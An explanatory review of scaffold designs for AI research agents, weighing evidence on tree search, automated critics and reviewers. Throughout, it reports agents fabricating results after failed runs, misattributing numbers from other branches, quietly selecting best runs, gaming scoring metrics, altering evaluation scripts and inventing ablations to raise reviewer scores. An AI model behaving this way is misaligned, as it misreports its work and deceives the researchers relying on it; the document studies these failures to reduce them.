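# Scaffold changes meant to stop AI research agents from fabricating results and doing shallow work

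## How research agents fail, and how to tell whether a remedy worked

An AI research agent is a language model, equipped with tools, that plans experiments, runs them and reports the results. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as one only if it chooses the next step itself in at least one stage of the research, without a person directing every step. The model works inside a scaffold, which is the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and checks, and that divides the work into stages and fixes their order. The model and the scaffold can each be swapped without changing the other.

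AI research agents can now produce a complete manuscript, with references and usually figures, in less than a day. Many of these manuscripts report numbers that the work does not support, or rest on experiments too limited to show anything. Developers have responded by changing the scaffold. They let the agent search over many experiments, add reviewers and critics, split the work among several agents, or block any claim not backed by a recorded run. Others argue that a better model would help more than any of these changes.

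### One run, from idea to paper

The first widely known system, the AI Scientist from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, worked through four stages in order. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) lists them as idea generation, experimentation, analysis and manuscript writing. Later systems keep roughly that order. ResearchArena, a deliberately minimal scaffold from Cornell University, leaves almost everything to the agent, which makes it easy to follow. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a field of computer science as a seed and a short written guideline for every stage. One of their runs started from the seed "compiler optimization" and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the researcher.

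In the ideation stage, the guideline has the agent read recent papers, check that its idea is new, and write a proposal that states a hypothesis and what would refute it. Next the agent turns the proposal into a plan that names datasets, metrics and baselines (existing methods to compare with its own), and estimates whether the plan fits the available computing time. Then it writes and runs the code. Each experiment gets its own folder with a script, the settings, the logs and a results file. If a step proves impossible, the agent is supposed to leave a note there explaining why. Finally it writes the paper, starting from the proposal and filling in the results. The guideline for this stage requires every number to match the results files exactly and forbids invented results.

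After ideation, experiments and writing, the agent scores its own output and revises it if the score falls below a threshold, for up to three rounds. An in-loop judge is a reviewer or critic, like this one, whose verdict the agent tries to improve by revising its work. A run's artifacts are the code, logs, settings and result files it leaves behind.

The compiler run produced a paper on how a compiler's successive transformations interact. The paper reported an evaluation on 87 benchmarks, but the artifacts supported only 20. Zhang and colleagues found the gap when they opened the code and outputs; someone reading only the manuscript would have had little reason to suspect it.

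### Fabrication, misattribution and shallow work

Fabrication means reporting results or work that the agent never produced. Another ResearchArena paper, by Moonshot AI's agent Kimi Code, is a clear example. It proposed a method for adapting image models to new conditions, but the benchmark figures were hard-coded as constants, and the "per-run" results came from random sampling around them. The paper also described two further analyses that had no code or logs.

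Misattribution is harder to spot. The agent reports a real number, but from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the sentence describes. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, give the example of an accuracy that the agent computed with a different random seed, data split or model. Someone who searches the files for that accuracy will find it and may conclude that the claim is correct. In the benchmark examined in the paper, misattributed numbers outnumber invented ones.

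Work is shallow when its experiments are too small, too few or too far from the plan to support its claim, even if every number is correct. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a ResearchArena paper about improving CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It tested the idea using a single frozen version of the model and CIFAR-10, a small, old image dataset. Zhang and colleagues judged these tests too narrow for any broad conclusion.

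A paper can also lack method-code alignment, meaning that its code implements something other than the method it describes. This fault can overlap with those above. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the forms it takes. The agent may leave out a module that the paper describes, define the module but never call it, replace the stated dataset with synthetic data, or let test answers leak into training. The reported numbers can then come from a real run and still be no evidence about the proposed method.

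These failures need different remedies. Checking that an experiment ran would catch the sampled constants, but not the accuracy from the wrong split or the CIFAR-10 study.

### The early evidence

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, were among the first outsiders to run the AI Scientist and check its output. They used GPT-4o as the model and gave the system a working template (a simple film-recommendation algorithm with one dataset) and two seed ideas about saving energy. The system added ten more ideas. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not repair. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained incorrect or invented numbers.

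The experiments that did run often had little substance. One of the seed ideas was e-fold cross-validation, which saves computing time by choosing how many times to split and retest the data as it runs, instead of fixing the number in advance as ordinary cross-validation does. The system planned to try four values for one setting but left it at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun ordinary cross-validation for comparison, and its results showed e-fold as more accurate, which by design it cannot be. Another manuscript presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up. On average, the system's first attempt added only 8% to the code template it was given, and later attempts added almost nothing.

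Beel and colleagues used one dataset, one template and one research topic, so their rates do not transfer to other settings. The individual errors they reported are concrete enough to be informative without the rates.

A few months later, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong et al., 2025) introduced 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning workshops, a plain scaffold called MLR-Agent, and an automated judge that could read the code and logs. The abstract reports fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases, a figure that later papers often repeat. It comes from ten hand-picked tasks on which Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the experiments. In eight of them, the judge found that the results came from synthesized or placeholder data. That is a bad result, but the sample is too small to tell us much about the true rate.

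Chen and colleagues found in the execution logs that fabrication often followed a failed run. In the case they trace in detail, the experiment would not execute, and the agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure. A human reviewer had already become suspicious because the scores were implausibly good. Explicit instructions not to fabricate did not stop the behaviour. Software can detect a crash, so a scaffold could intervene at that point.

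Chen and colleagues also compared their agent with the second version of the AI Scientist on the same ten tasks. Two judge models searched the papers for faults, and human annotators checked the evidence for each one. Faked results and methods missing from the code each appeared in more than half of the tasks for both systems, and in nearly all of the AI Scientist's papers. These counts are probably too low, because the annotators checked only the faults the judges had flagged.

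### Three agents in one scaffold

ResearchArena has a larger and more recent sample. Zhang and colleagues ran three agents on 13 seeds, three times each, producing 117 papers, 39 per agent. Two of the authors then reviewed every paper alongside its artifacts. Besides the mismatches between paper and files, they looked for references that were fake or had wrong details, and for two kinds of shallow work. They called a paper underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset or one random seed where the claim needed several, or if it presented itself as only a pilot. They recorded a plan/execution mismatch if the agent had dropped part of its plan, such as a baseline or an ablation.

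| Agent and model | Paper does not match artifacts | Fake or faulty references | Underpowered | Plan/execution mismatch | Experiments planned per run | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41.0% | 20.5% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 25.6% | 17.9% | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82.1% | 33.3% | 13.2 | 4.1 |

The first column measures how often a paper disagrees with its artifacts, which is broader than fabrication. Zhang and colleagues put it under "fabricated results", but it also includes papers whose text names components or settings that differ from the code, and it would include a number taken from the wrong run.

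Codex writes by far the cleanest papers, yet its studies are underpowered more often than Claude Code's. Zhang and colleagues connect the two by noting that Codex plans few experiments and labels many of its studies as pilots, so it has less to misreport. Kimi Code plans the most but spends the least time, and it leaves much of what it promises undone. Claude Code runs longest and does the least shallow work, but it sometimes inflates its claims when the evidence is weak, as in the compiler paper.

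Some of the shallow work may come from the scaffold itself. The guidelines repeatedly call for a fixed random seed, to make runs reproducible, and the inspectors then counted a single seed against a paper when chance could affect the comparison. Lack of hardware seems a weaker explanation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the eight most compute-intensive seeds with Codex on much faster processors, reviewers with access to the artifacts scored the papers slightly lower than before. However, this compares only scores, because the paper doesn't give a second count of failures.

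The spread from 5% to 77% arose within one scaffold with one set of written rules, so those rules alone do not ensure honest reporting. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each put their own software between the model and ResearchArena. Switching agents therefore changes both the model and that software, so the comparison does not isolate the model's effect.

### What counts as help

A remedy helped if an independent audit finds fewer failures with the model and tasks held fixed. The auditor can be a person, a program or another model, but it must check the paper against the artifacts, and the agent must not have revised its work to satisfy that check. If the in-loop judge's score rises while the audit finds as many failures as before, the paper is no sounder and the judge now wrongly approves it.

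The usual way to hold the rest fixed is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes one component from a system, leaves everything else unchanged and compares the outcomes. To measure what a critic contributes, the experimenter would run the same model on the same tasks with and without the critic, then audit both sets of papers. Many ablations skip the audit and instead compare scores from the system's own judge or a very similar one. This comparison shows that the critic raises the judge's scores, which is almost guaranteed because the agent has been revising its papers to satisfy a critic with much the same criteria.

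ResearchArena shows how much a system's own score can differ from an audit. When the agents revised their experiments after scoring themselves, the score rose in 78% of rounds for Codex, 88% for Claude Code and 91% for Kimi Code, by an average of two points or a little more. Zhang and colleagues call self-refinement effective at this stage. Kimi Code's self-scores rose at least as much as those of the other two, yet 77% of its finished papers did not match their own files. The revisions may have removed some errors, but nobody audited the drafts before revision, and the scores alone can't establish whether they did.

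A judge from outside the loop can also be unreliable. In the comparison between MLR-Agent and the second AI Scientist, two judge models scored the same papers and disagreed about which system was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the AI Scientist 5.0 out of ten overall and MLR-Agent 2.2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them 3.5 and 5.7. Chen and colleagues report the averages, 4.25 for the AI Scientist and 3.95 for MLR-Agent, which put the AI Scientist slightly ahead but hide the disagreement. The comparison also didn't hold the model fixed, since the AI Scientist used OpenAI's o4-mini throughout while MLR-Agent handed its experiments to Claude Code. It is unclear whether this is why the Claude judge preferred MLR-Agent's papers. Judges can disagree as much about absolute scores as about rankings. When ResearchArena's three agents reviewed the same 117 papers, their average scores differed by as much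 as 2.8 points.

A strict reviewer can still miss serious flaws. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts in the test by Beel and colleagues, but it did not catch the flawed results or even the missing sections. Its main complaint was the single small dataset, which was part of the template the testers had supplied. The reviewer had access only to the text of each paper. This is called manuscript-only review. In artifact-aware review, the reviewer can also open the code, logs and result files.

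An audit has to count more than one kind of failure, as Codex shows. A remedy that led an agent to run one tiny experiment and report it faithfully would eliminate fabrication but still produce a worthless paper. The audit also needs a large enough sample. Codex's 5% is two papers out of 39, and on ten tasks a fall from eight bad papers to six could easily be luck.

Auditors need to read the code as well as run it. Running it shows whether the reported figures can be reproduced, but as Shen and colleagues point out, the code may not implement the method in the paper. Auditors can check for the method by reading the code, though this cannot establish that the figures came from it. Both checks depend on artifacts that are often missing. Shen and colleagues assessed 188 repositories from an automated research system and set aside 92 as impossible to verify, mostly because a dataset or a trained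 model was unavailable. Of the 24 working systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

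## The case for searching over many experiments

The first AI Scientist started from a code template and ran one experiment after another, basing each change on the previous result. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), who built its successor, the AI Scientist-v2, observed that this often led to short-sighted experiments. If the first idea or its implementation is poor, every later experiment builds on it, and the agent keeps refining a weak result because it has no alternative.

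Their remedy is to keep all experiments as nodes in a tree and let the agent return to any of them. When one branch stops improving, the scaffold can grow another from an earlier node.

Agents seem to need help searching over many experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two trials in which frontier agents spent six days on research questions from unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. The trials found five recurring faults, including poor backtracking from dead ends, and a second model in a different scaffold showed the same faults.

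A tree can also make the experiments more thorough, because the scaffold can reserve some nodes for ablations and others for repeating a result with new random seeds. It may also reduce fabrication, which often followed a failed run in the tests by Chen and colleagues. In a tree, a crash ends only one branch, and other branches may still have real results to report.

### How the AI Scientist-v2 searches

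An experiment manager, which is a language-model agent, leads the work through four stages. The first builds a minimal prototype of the idea and ends once a prototype runs. The second tunes hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and ends when the training curves level off and the code works on at least two datasets. The third carries out the research plan and the fourth runs ablations, and each ends when its computing budget runs out. If experiments in the third stage finish in much less than the allotted time, the system suggests making them more complex, which directly guards against shallow work.

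All four stages build their part of the tree in the same way. For each new node, a language model writes a short plan and the Python code for it, and the system runs the code. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy and stores the error message. If it runs, the script saves its measurements to files and the system plots them. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, then inspects the plots. If it finds a missing legend or a misleading axis, the system also marks the node as buggy.

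In each round the system picks several nodes and expands them in parallel. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy node and creates a child that tries to repair the code using the stored error. Otherwise it searches best-first, expanding the working node that looks most promising. A language model chooses that node based on the measurements, the course of training and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage a model selects one node as the root of the next.

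Some nodes are specialized. For hyperparameter and ablation nodes, the system checks a record of what it has already tried so that it doesn't repeat it. Replication nodes rerun their parent's experiment with different random seeds. Aggregation nodes combine the replications into figures with a mean and a standard deviation, without running new experiments.

A language model then writes the paper in a single pass, and a reasoning model revises it. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google audited the system in *ScientistOne* (2026) and found that the writing model receives summaries of all four stages, including the ablations, and not only of the node whose code counts as the final solution. The writing model must therefore match each number to the right experiment.

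### Three submissions to a workshop

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% and above the acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had arranged beforehand.

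Nobody edited anything within a run, but the team picked three of the roughly forty ideas the system proposed. The system then ran each idea several times with different seeds, and the team submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues are open about this selection. They wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would, so the acceptance is weak evidence about a typical run.

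The accepted paper tested a penalty meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the penalty did not help. When the team read the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. They also found a figure that contradicted the paper's text about which of two models did better. The team reports that reviewers asked for a clearer rationale, more architectures and more varied tasks, but does not mention them raising either fault.

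The tree search did not prevent shallow work either. The original idea was to use established test sets and real tasks such as machine translation, but the finished paper used only synthetic arithmetic expressions. Yamada and colleagues considered its experiments limited, and they judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

### Choosing what to expand

Later systems have mostly changed how the search chooses its next step. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* that a node's score mixes the quality of an idea with the quality of the code that tests it. An untuned strong method can score below a tuned weak one, and a search that follows the scores will then abandon the strong method. In their system, ARTS, a reasoning model reads the code and logs of earlier nodes to work out why each scored as it did, then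 chooses which node to expand and which hypothesis to test next. A separate coding model implements the choice.

One of the paper's examples is a task on recordings of brain activity, where a lower score is better. The first network ARTS tried scored 0.557, and two variations on it did worse. AIRA, a tree search guided by scores, abandoned the same family of networks after similar setbacks and switched to hand-crafted features, with scores as bad as 9.43. ARTS kept the family because its reasoning model detected from the logs that both variations were still improving when their training stopped, and it eventually reached 0.467.

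ARTS had the best score on 16 of 22 tasks, and its average normalized score was 15.3% above that of the strongest rival. The same experiments give less support to tree search in general. Juneja and colleagues also ran a linear agent with the same coding model and eight-hour limit. It did better than AIRA on 10 tasks, worse on 11 and equally well on one. Many of the differences are small, and three runs per task are too few to show whether they are real. Still, using a tree does not seem to raise scores much by itself, and how the agent chooses among branches may matter more.

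These figures are all task scores, the best validation score that each run reached. ARTS returns its best experiment rather than a manuscript, so there is no paper to audit for false claims. Juneja and colleagues do restore the evaluation scripts before scoring, because agents sometimes alter them. EvoScientist, another 2026 system, uses several agents that evolve as they work, but Meng and colleagues did not include it in their audit.

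Meng and colleagues did measure integrity, and their system, ScientistOne, also searches over parallel branches. When they widened its search on a scheduling problem from 5 branches to 20, its best score rose from 3,636 to 4,255. Part of that gain may be luck, since other runs with 5 branches scored as high as 3,906. Extra branches made almost no difference on three of their five problems.

### A real number from the wrong branch

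Meng and colleagues gave the AI Scientist-v2 five optimisation problems from computer-systems research and ran it three times on each. They then re-ran the final code to check whether it produced the score in the paper, leaving out one problem because its score depends on the hardware. The code reproduced the score for only 5 of the remaining 12 papers.

In four of the seven failures, the writer had taken the score from a different stage of the search. In the clearest case, a paper on placing language models across processors reported a score of 25.39, but the chosen program had scored 22.79. The higher number was a real score from an ablation node, misattributed to the chosen program.

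Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, and in most of the four cases the error made the system look better. In one, however, the paper reported a score 4.7% worse than the chosen program's, so some of these errors may just be confusion about which summary belongs to which program. Either way, the tree makes the error easier, because an agent that has kept dozens of experiments has dozens of plausible wrong numbers it could report.

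The tasks did not suit this system, which distorts part of the audit. The AI Scientist-v2 is designed to train machine-learning models, and in most of the initial runs it trained neural networks instead of solving the problems. The Google team rewrote the goals of all four stages and 14 passages in the prompts. Even then, the tuning stage encouraged the agent to try many settings at once. In 10 of 15 runs, the agent broke the task's rules by importing the scoring program and tuning its solution against it. The extra tuning code also made it harder to compare the final program with the method in the paper, and only 5 of 15 papers passed that comparison.

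For this reason, Meng and colleagues advise against comparing the AI Scientist-v2 with other systems on rule-breaking or method-code alignment. They consider the other two checks valid. One covers scores, and the other looked for invented references and found none among the system's 159.

The score check also has problems. In two of the seven failures, the program had a tuning loop that ran during the search but not when the auditors re-ran the code, because they had set one environment variable differently. One of these programs scored 26.26 with the loop and 22.34 without it. The *ScientistOne* paper also gives two accounts of how the final code was chosen. In one, it came from the best node of the first two stages. In the other, the Google team took the highest-scoring node from all four stages but did not have the papers rewritten, so the papers still described a node that a language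 model had picked. Under the second account, the ablation node that scored 25.39 should have been the final solution.

The wrong-branch error is well documented, because Meng and colleagues traced the 25.39 to a specific entry in the ablation summary. The rate of seven failures in twelve is less certain, since some of the failures may come from the adaptation. But the AI Scientist-v2's debugging branches evidently do not prevent fabrication, because it also faked results in nearly all of its papers on Chen and colleagues' machine-learning tasks, which are the kind it was designed for.

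### Why the best of many looks too good

A search can mislead even when the writer copies every number from the right node, because the reported run is chosen for having the best result, and the best result tends to be partly due to luck.

Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a method, each of which would average 80% accuracy over many runs. The random seed shifts the score of any single run, with a standard deviation of one point. The agent runs each variant once and keeps the highest score. If the noise is normally distributed, that score will be about 81.87% on average, or 1.87 points too high, even though all 20 variants are equally good.

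The excess grows with the number of variants, quickly at first and then slowly. For n variants, it is the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws, which is n∫xφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹dx. Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x.

| Equally good variants tried | Expected excess of the best, with noise of 1 point |
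|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

An agent that compares the best of 20 variants with a baseline it ran once will, on average, report a gain of nearly two points for changes that do nothing. The number will match the logs, and rerunning the code may well reproduce it if the seed is fixed, so a check that only traces numbers to runs would pass it. The bias is worst when the variants perform about equally well. If one of them is ten points better than the rest, it will win almost every time, and luck will hardly inflate its score.

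Replication can correct for lucky seeds, provided the average leaves out the run that won. In the example, five new runs of the winner would average 80, while four new runs plus the original would average about 80.4. The AI Scientist-v2 has replication nodes for this purpose, but they help only if the writer uses their average.

A search scores all its variants on the same validation data, so the winner may also be lucky in suiting those particular examples. Rerunning it with new seeds does not correct for this. To measure the gap between validation and test performance, the agent needs data the search did not use.

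Meng and colleagues did not maintain that separation when they also tested ScientistOne on MLE-Bench, a set of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The official rules allow one submission, but the researchers let the agent obtain its test score up to 16 times and use those scores to choose its best models. They disclose this and argue that it resembles a real competition, where entrants receive feedback from a public leaderboard. ScientistOne's medals there may still be partly due to selection on the test data.

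Other agents have selected results without saying so. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. The test gives agents the task of discovering a machine-learning technique that improves performance as much as one from a recent paper their models had never seen. The human-made technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved only 15% of its gains, although they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

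The agents' reports made their results look better than they were. Drawing on the full InnovationEval report, Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe agents that launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Once the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

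More attempts also give an agent more chances to find a flaw in the scoring. One problem in ScientistOne's search was to find a better arrangement of tabular data. When each node could score 4 versions of its solution, almost no nodes gamed the metric. With 8 versions per node, about half did, and with 20, about 70% did. Wider trees with 4 versions per node had lower rates, even though they contained more nodes. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact percentages mean little, but the increase is steep.

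Selecting by score favours solutions that exploit a loophole whenever doing so scores higher than honest work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions, each the best of three attempts by one model at one task. Sixteen exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, more than five times the number that used a novel approach.

### Fixes for the search

The wrong-branch error suggests giving the writer only the chosen node's results and labeling its ablations clearly. Meng and colleagues did not test this change directly. Doing so would mean running the AI Scientist-v2 on machine-learning tasks, once with the current hand-off and once with the restricted one, and counting how many scores reproduce in each case.

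ScientistOne's writer still receives the ablation results, but before drafting starts, a program checks that the headline score equals the score of the chosen run. All 12 of its papers passed the audit's score check. This is encouraging, but ScientistOne differs from the AI Scientist-v2 in many other ways, and Meng and colleagues report no version without this step, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

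Correcting for selection bias requires a new measurement. The agent would choose the best-scoring variant on validation data, run it with new seeds on test data that the search never used, and report that score along with the number of variants tried. The statistical case for this is solid, but there is less evidence from research agents. InnovationEval comes close to a test, since most of the claimed gain disappeared when the evaluators corrected for selection. But they made that correction after the fact, so it does not show that a scaffold can make an agent keep its test data separate.

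Developers can also limit how often each node may score its solution and use the budget for more branches. ScientistOne's widest tree did at least as well as its most intensive one on four of five problems, while allowing a fifth as many scored versions per node. Judging by those single runs, limiting scores this way hurts performance little and leads to less gaming. But a wider tree produces more candidates to choose from, which makes the fresh test score more important.

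## The case for automated reviewers and critics

A search keeps the experiment with the best score, but that experiment may not support what the paper will claim. In human research, other people do much of the checking. A supervisor asks for a missing baseline, or a referee doubts that the gain comes from the new component, and the researchers either run another experiment or weaken the claim. Developers add automated reviewers and critics to a scaffold to question a research agent's work in the same way.

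It is easier to notice that a paper tests its method on only one dataset than to design a study without that flaw, so a model that plans weak experiments may still recognise them when it reviews a paper. A separate reviewer also reads the draft without seeing the history of the run, so it is less likely to fill gaps in the paper with things only the writer knew.

### From a final grade to a critic at every stage

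The first AI Scientist reviewed a paper only after writing it. A language model read the manuscript, filled in a conference review form and gave a score. The developers suggested that the review could guide a revision or the choice of the next idea, but the experiments were already over by then. In tests by Beel and colleagues, for example, the review criticized the use of a single small dataset when it was too late to add another.

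ScientistTwo (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google, has a critic at almost every step. Given a published machine-learning paper and its code, the system tries to beat the published method and write a paper about the result. At each stage, one agent produces a candidate, such as an idea, a set of results or a draft. A critic then accepts it, rejects it or returns it with comments for another agent to act on, up to a fixed number of rounds.

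The critics check different things at different stages. An idea first has to be novel. It then has to beat the published method on a small part of the benchmark before the system spends money on running the full one. If it does, the system runs ablations, and a critic checks whether the gain comes from the part that is supposed to be new.

In one case this check prevented a misleading claim. ScientistTwo had modified TeCh, a model for medical time series, and its version beat the original on five of six metrics. Ablations showed that most of the gain came from training techniques that would help many models, such as label smoothing, so the critic did not count the result as a contribution. AutoSOTA, a system that tunes existing code to raise one benchmark figure, had reported a 4.45% improvement on the same model from a wider network and label smoothing.

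The critic in this example had experimental results to judge and could reject the idea. This shows that the mechanism can work, but Nam and colleagues don't report how often such rejections were correct, so the example doesn't show how reliable it is.

Once there is a draft, an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer scores it from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, a planning agent turns the reviewer's criticisms into a list of experiments, a coding agent runs them, and a third agent revises the paper using the review and the new results. The system allows two rounds of this. Gemini 3.6 Flash does the reviewing, while Claude Code with Opus 4.8 runs the experiments and revises the text, so the model that revises the paper does not also review it.

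Finally, a meta-reviewer decides whether the paper is ready or the method needs more work. If the method needs work, the system revises it once and keeps the new version only if its results are better. In Nam and colleagues' example, on making a language model forget selected training data, the revision raised the overall score from 0.897 to 0.916.

These last reviewers can ask for changes but cannot block a paper. A draft that still scores below 8 after two rounds goes on to the meta-reviewer, and if the revised method is no better, the system releases the earlier version. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the 86 finished papers, so the system released seven that ScholarPeer did not accept.

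### Scores by round

Nam and colleagues measured the effect of review on 49 papers, each of which started from a spotlight paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The manuscripts were judged by ScholarPeer and by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that had no part in the revisions.

| Version of the paper | ScholarPeer score | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford score | Stanford accepts |
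|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, no rebuttal agent | 5.2 | 46.9% | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| After one round with the rebuttal agent | 6.9 | 79.6% | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| After two rounds with the rebuttal agent | 7.6 | 93.9% | 5.7 | 69.4% |

ScholarPeer's average score rose by 2.4 points over the two rounds of revision, and the Stanford reviewer's rose by 0.1. Nam and colleagues say the ScholarPeer rise is unsurprising because the system revises papers in response to ScholarPeer's reviews. They put more weight on the Stanford reviewer, which accepted 24 of the 49 first drafts and 36 of the papers after one round. Chance would not easily explain a change that large, so the first round probably did make the papers more convincing to a reviewer whose feedback had not guided the revisions.

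In the second round, however, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers while the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. The drop of two could be luck, but there is no sign that the second round improved anything except the ScholarPeer score, which the system was trying to raise.

The stopping rule may also have raised ScholarPeer's scores. Suppose ScholarPeer's judgments vary enough that it would give a certain paper an 8 on 30% of readings. The system can submit the draft and two revisions, and it stops at the first 8. Even if the revisions change nothing of substance, the paper has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting an 8. This is the same problem as reporting the best of several experiments, but it applies only if the reported scores are the ones on which the loop stopped.

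Acceptance by the Stanford reviewer is also a rough measure. It accepted 49.0% of these first drafts and 75.8% of the papers that ScientistTwo wrote from NeurIPS problems, even though both sets had an average score of 5.6. Zhang and colleagues found that it accepted 52% of the papers that human reviewers had rejected from ICLR 2025.

The experiment also had no condition in which the system revised the text in response to a review without running new experiments. The first drafts had neither a review nor a rebuttal agent, and the later versions had both, so the gain in the first round could come from the extra experiments, better writing, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers could give two copies of the system the same first drafts and reviews, let one run new experiments and limit the other to editing, and then audit both sets of papers against their files.

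Nine experienced researchers also compared 33 of the finished papers with human-written papers accepted at a conference. On a five-point scale where 3 means equal quality, they gave ScientistTwo 3.5 for its baselines and benchmarks, 2.9 for the soundness of its methods and 3.0 overall. These ratings are better evidence of quality than an automated score, but they cover only finished papers, so they don't show what the reviews contributed.

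### An experiment on request

One of the rebuttal reports covers a reviewer's complaint about ScientistTwo's paper on TabHarmony, a method that adds derived columns to a table before a pretrained model makes predictions from it. The paper reported tests with one such model, and the reviewer asked whether the method would work with others.

The rebuttal agent adapted the method to another pretrained model, TabPFN v2, and ran it on 50 datasets with five random seeds each. The runs took about an hour on eight GPUs. This experiment properly answers the question and addresses a common kind of shallow work.

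The results were weak. On the 30 classification datasets, TabHarmony won on 4, lost on 2 and made no meaningful difference on 24. The average score rose from 0.8938 to 0.8942, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of the four wins was an increase from 0.487 to 0.499, both no better than guessing. The average improvement was larger on the 20 regression datasets, but it came from a handful of them.

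The report describes the gains as uneven but "real and backbone-transferable", meaning they carry over to another model. This overstates the result, since the method made no difference on most of the datasets. The summary also lists three losses on the regression datasets, but the table shows four on which the error rose by at least 0.5%. So an agent can miscount or oversell a result even when it runs the experiment a reviewer requests. Still, the experiment produces numbers that anyone with the files can use to correct the conclusion.

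New experiments are also expensive. On the NeurIPS problems, ScientistTwo took about two and a half days and $3,765 per paper, and review and rebuttal were among the slower stages. ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each. The systems do different tasks with different models, so the difference in cost doesn't measure the price of review, but it explains why a developer might prefer a reviewer that only asks for edits.

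### What the integrity audit found

Nam and colleagues also checked papers against their artifacts, using the four checks that Meng and colleagues developed for ScientistOne. Three refinement agents prepare ScientistTwo's papers for these checks. One looks for solutions that break the rules of the task, another searches for the references online, and the third compares the method section with the code. Nam and colleagues audited versions of the system with different refinement agents switched on.

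| Refinement agents in use | Scores reproduced | Rule violations | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 19 of 1,840 | 39 of 50 |
| Rules | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 19 of 1,817 | 38 of 49 |
| Rules and references | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 38 of 49 |
| Rules, references and method | 49 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 1,814 | 49 of 49 |

The scores were reproducible in every version, so the refinement agents cannot be the reason for their reproducibility. Nam and colleagues attribute it to the coding agent's instructions, which require self-contained scripts that someone else can run. The rules agent removed the one violation by discarding the paper that contained it.

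The largest change is in the last column. Without the third refinement agent, about a fifth of the papers described a method that differed from their code. The ablation removed only the refinement agents, so these papers had apparently gone through the same peer review as the others. If so, peer review based on the manuscript left the mismatches in place, and the system fixed them only when an agent compared the manuscript with the code.

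The system made the papers match their code by rewriting the method section rather than the code. This is honest, because the code produced the results, but it doesn't improve the experiment. If the code lacks a component central to the original idea, the corrected paper accurately describes a different and perhaps less interesting method.

The perfect score in the last column also calls for some caution, because the audit largely repeats a check already used to correct the papers. A coding agent compares each paper with its code, and a writing agent corrects the differences. The other columns are more objective, since they depend on whether a reference exists and whether a rerun gives the reported number.

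The audit gives no results for a version without peer review, so it cannot show whether reviews prevent false claims. It does show that a system can respond to reviewers without filling its papers with scores that fail to reproduce, a problem another system had.

### When the writer can only change the text

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Tokyo system that also starts from a published paper and its code. The system finishes all its experiments, including ablations, before it begins to write. The writing agent then revises the draft in three rounds, using feedback on its logic, layout and figures, as well as reviews from the automated reviewers that came with the two versions of the AI Scientist.

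During development, the reviewer sometimes objected that a paper had too few ablation studies. The writing agent often responded by inventing them, and the review score went up. Miyai and colleagues point out that the reviewer could not detect this because it saw only the paper. A person would have had to go through all the result files to catch it.

An agent can fabricate evidence in response to a review without intending to deceive. Its task is to revise the paper to answer the review. If it can't run a requested experiment, it can admit that the evidence is missing, which leaves the reviewer's objection in place, or it can write a paragraph that looks like the missing evidence. A reviewer that sees only the text will usually rate the version with the fabricated paragraph higher. More specific requests from the reviewer also give the agent more guidance on what to invent.

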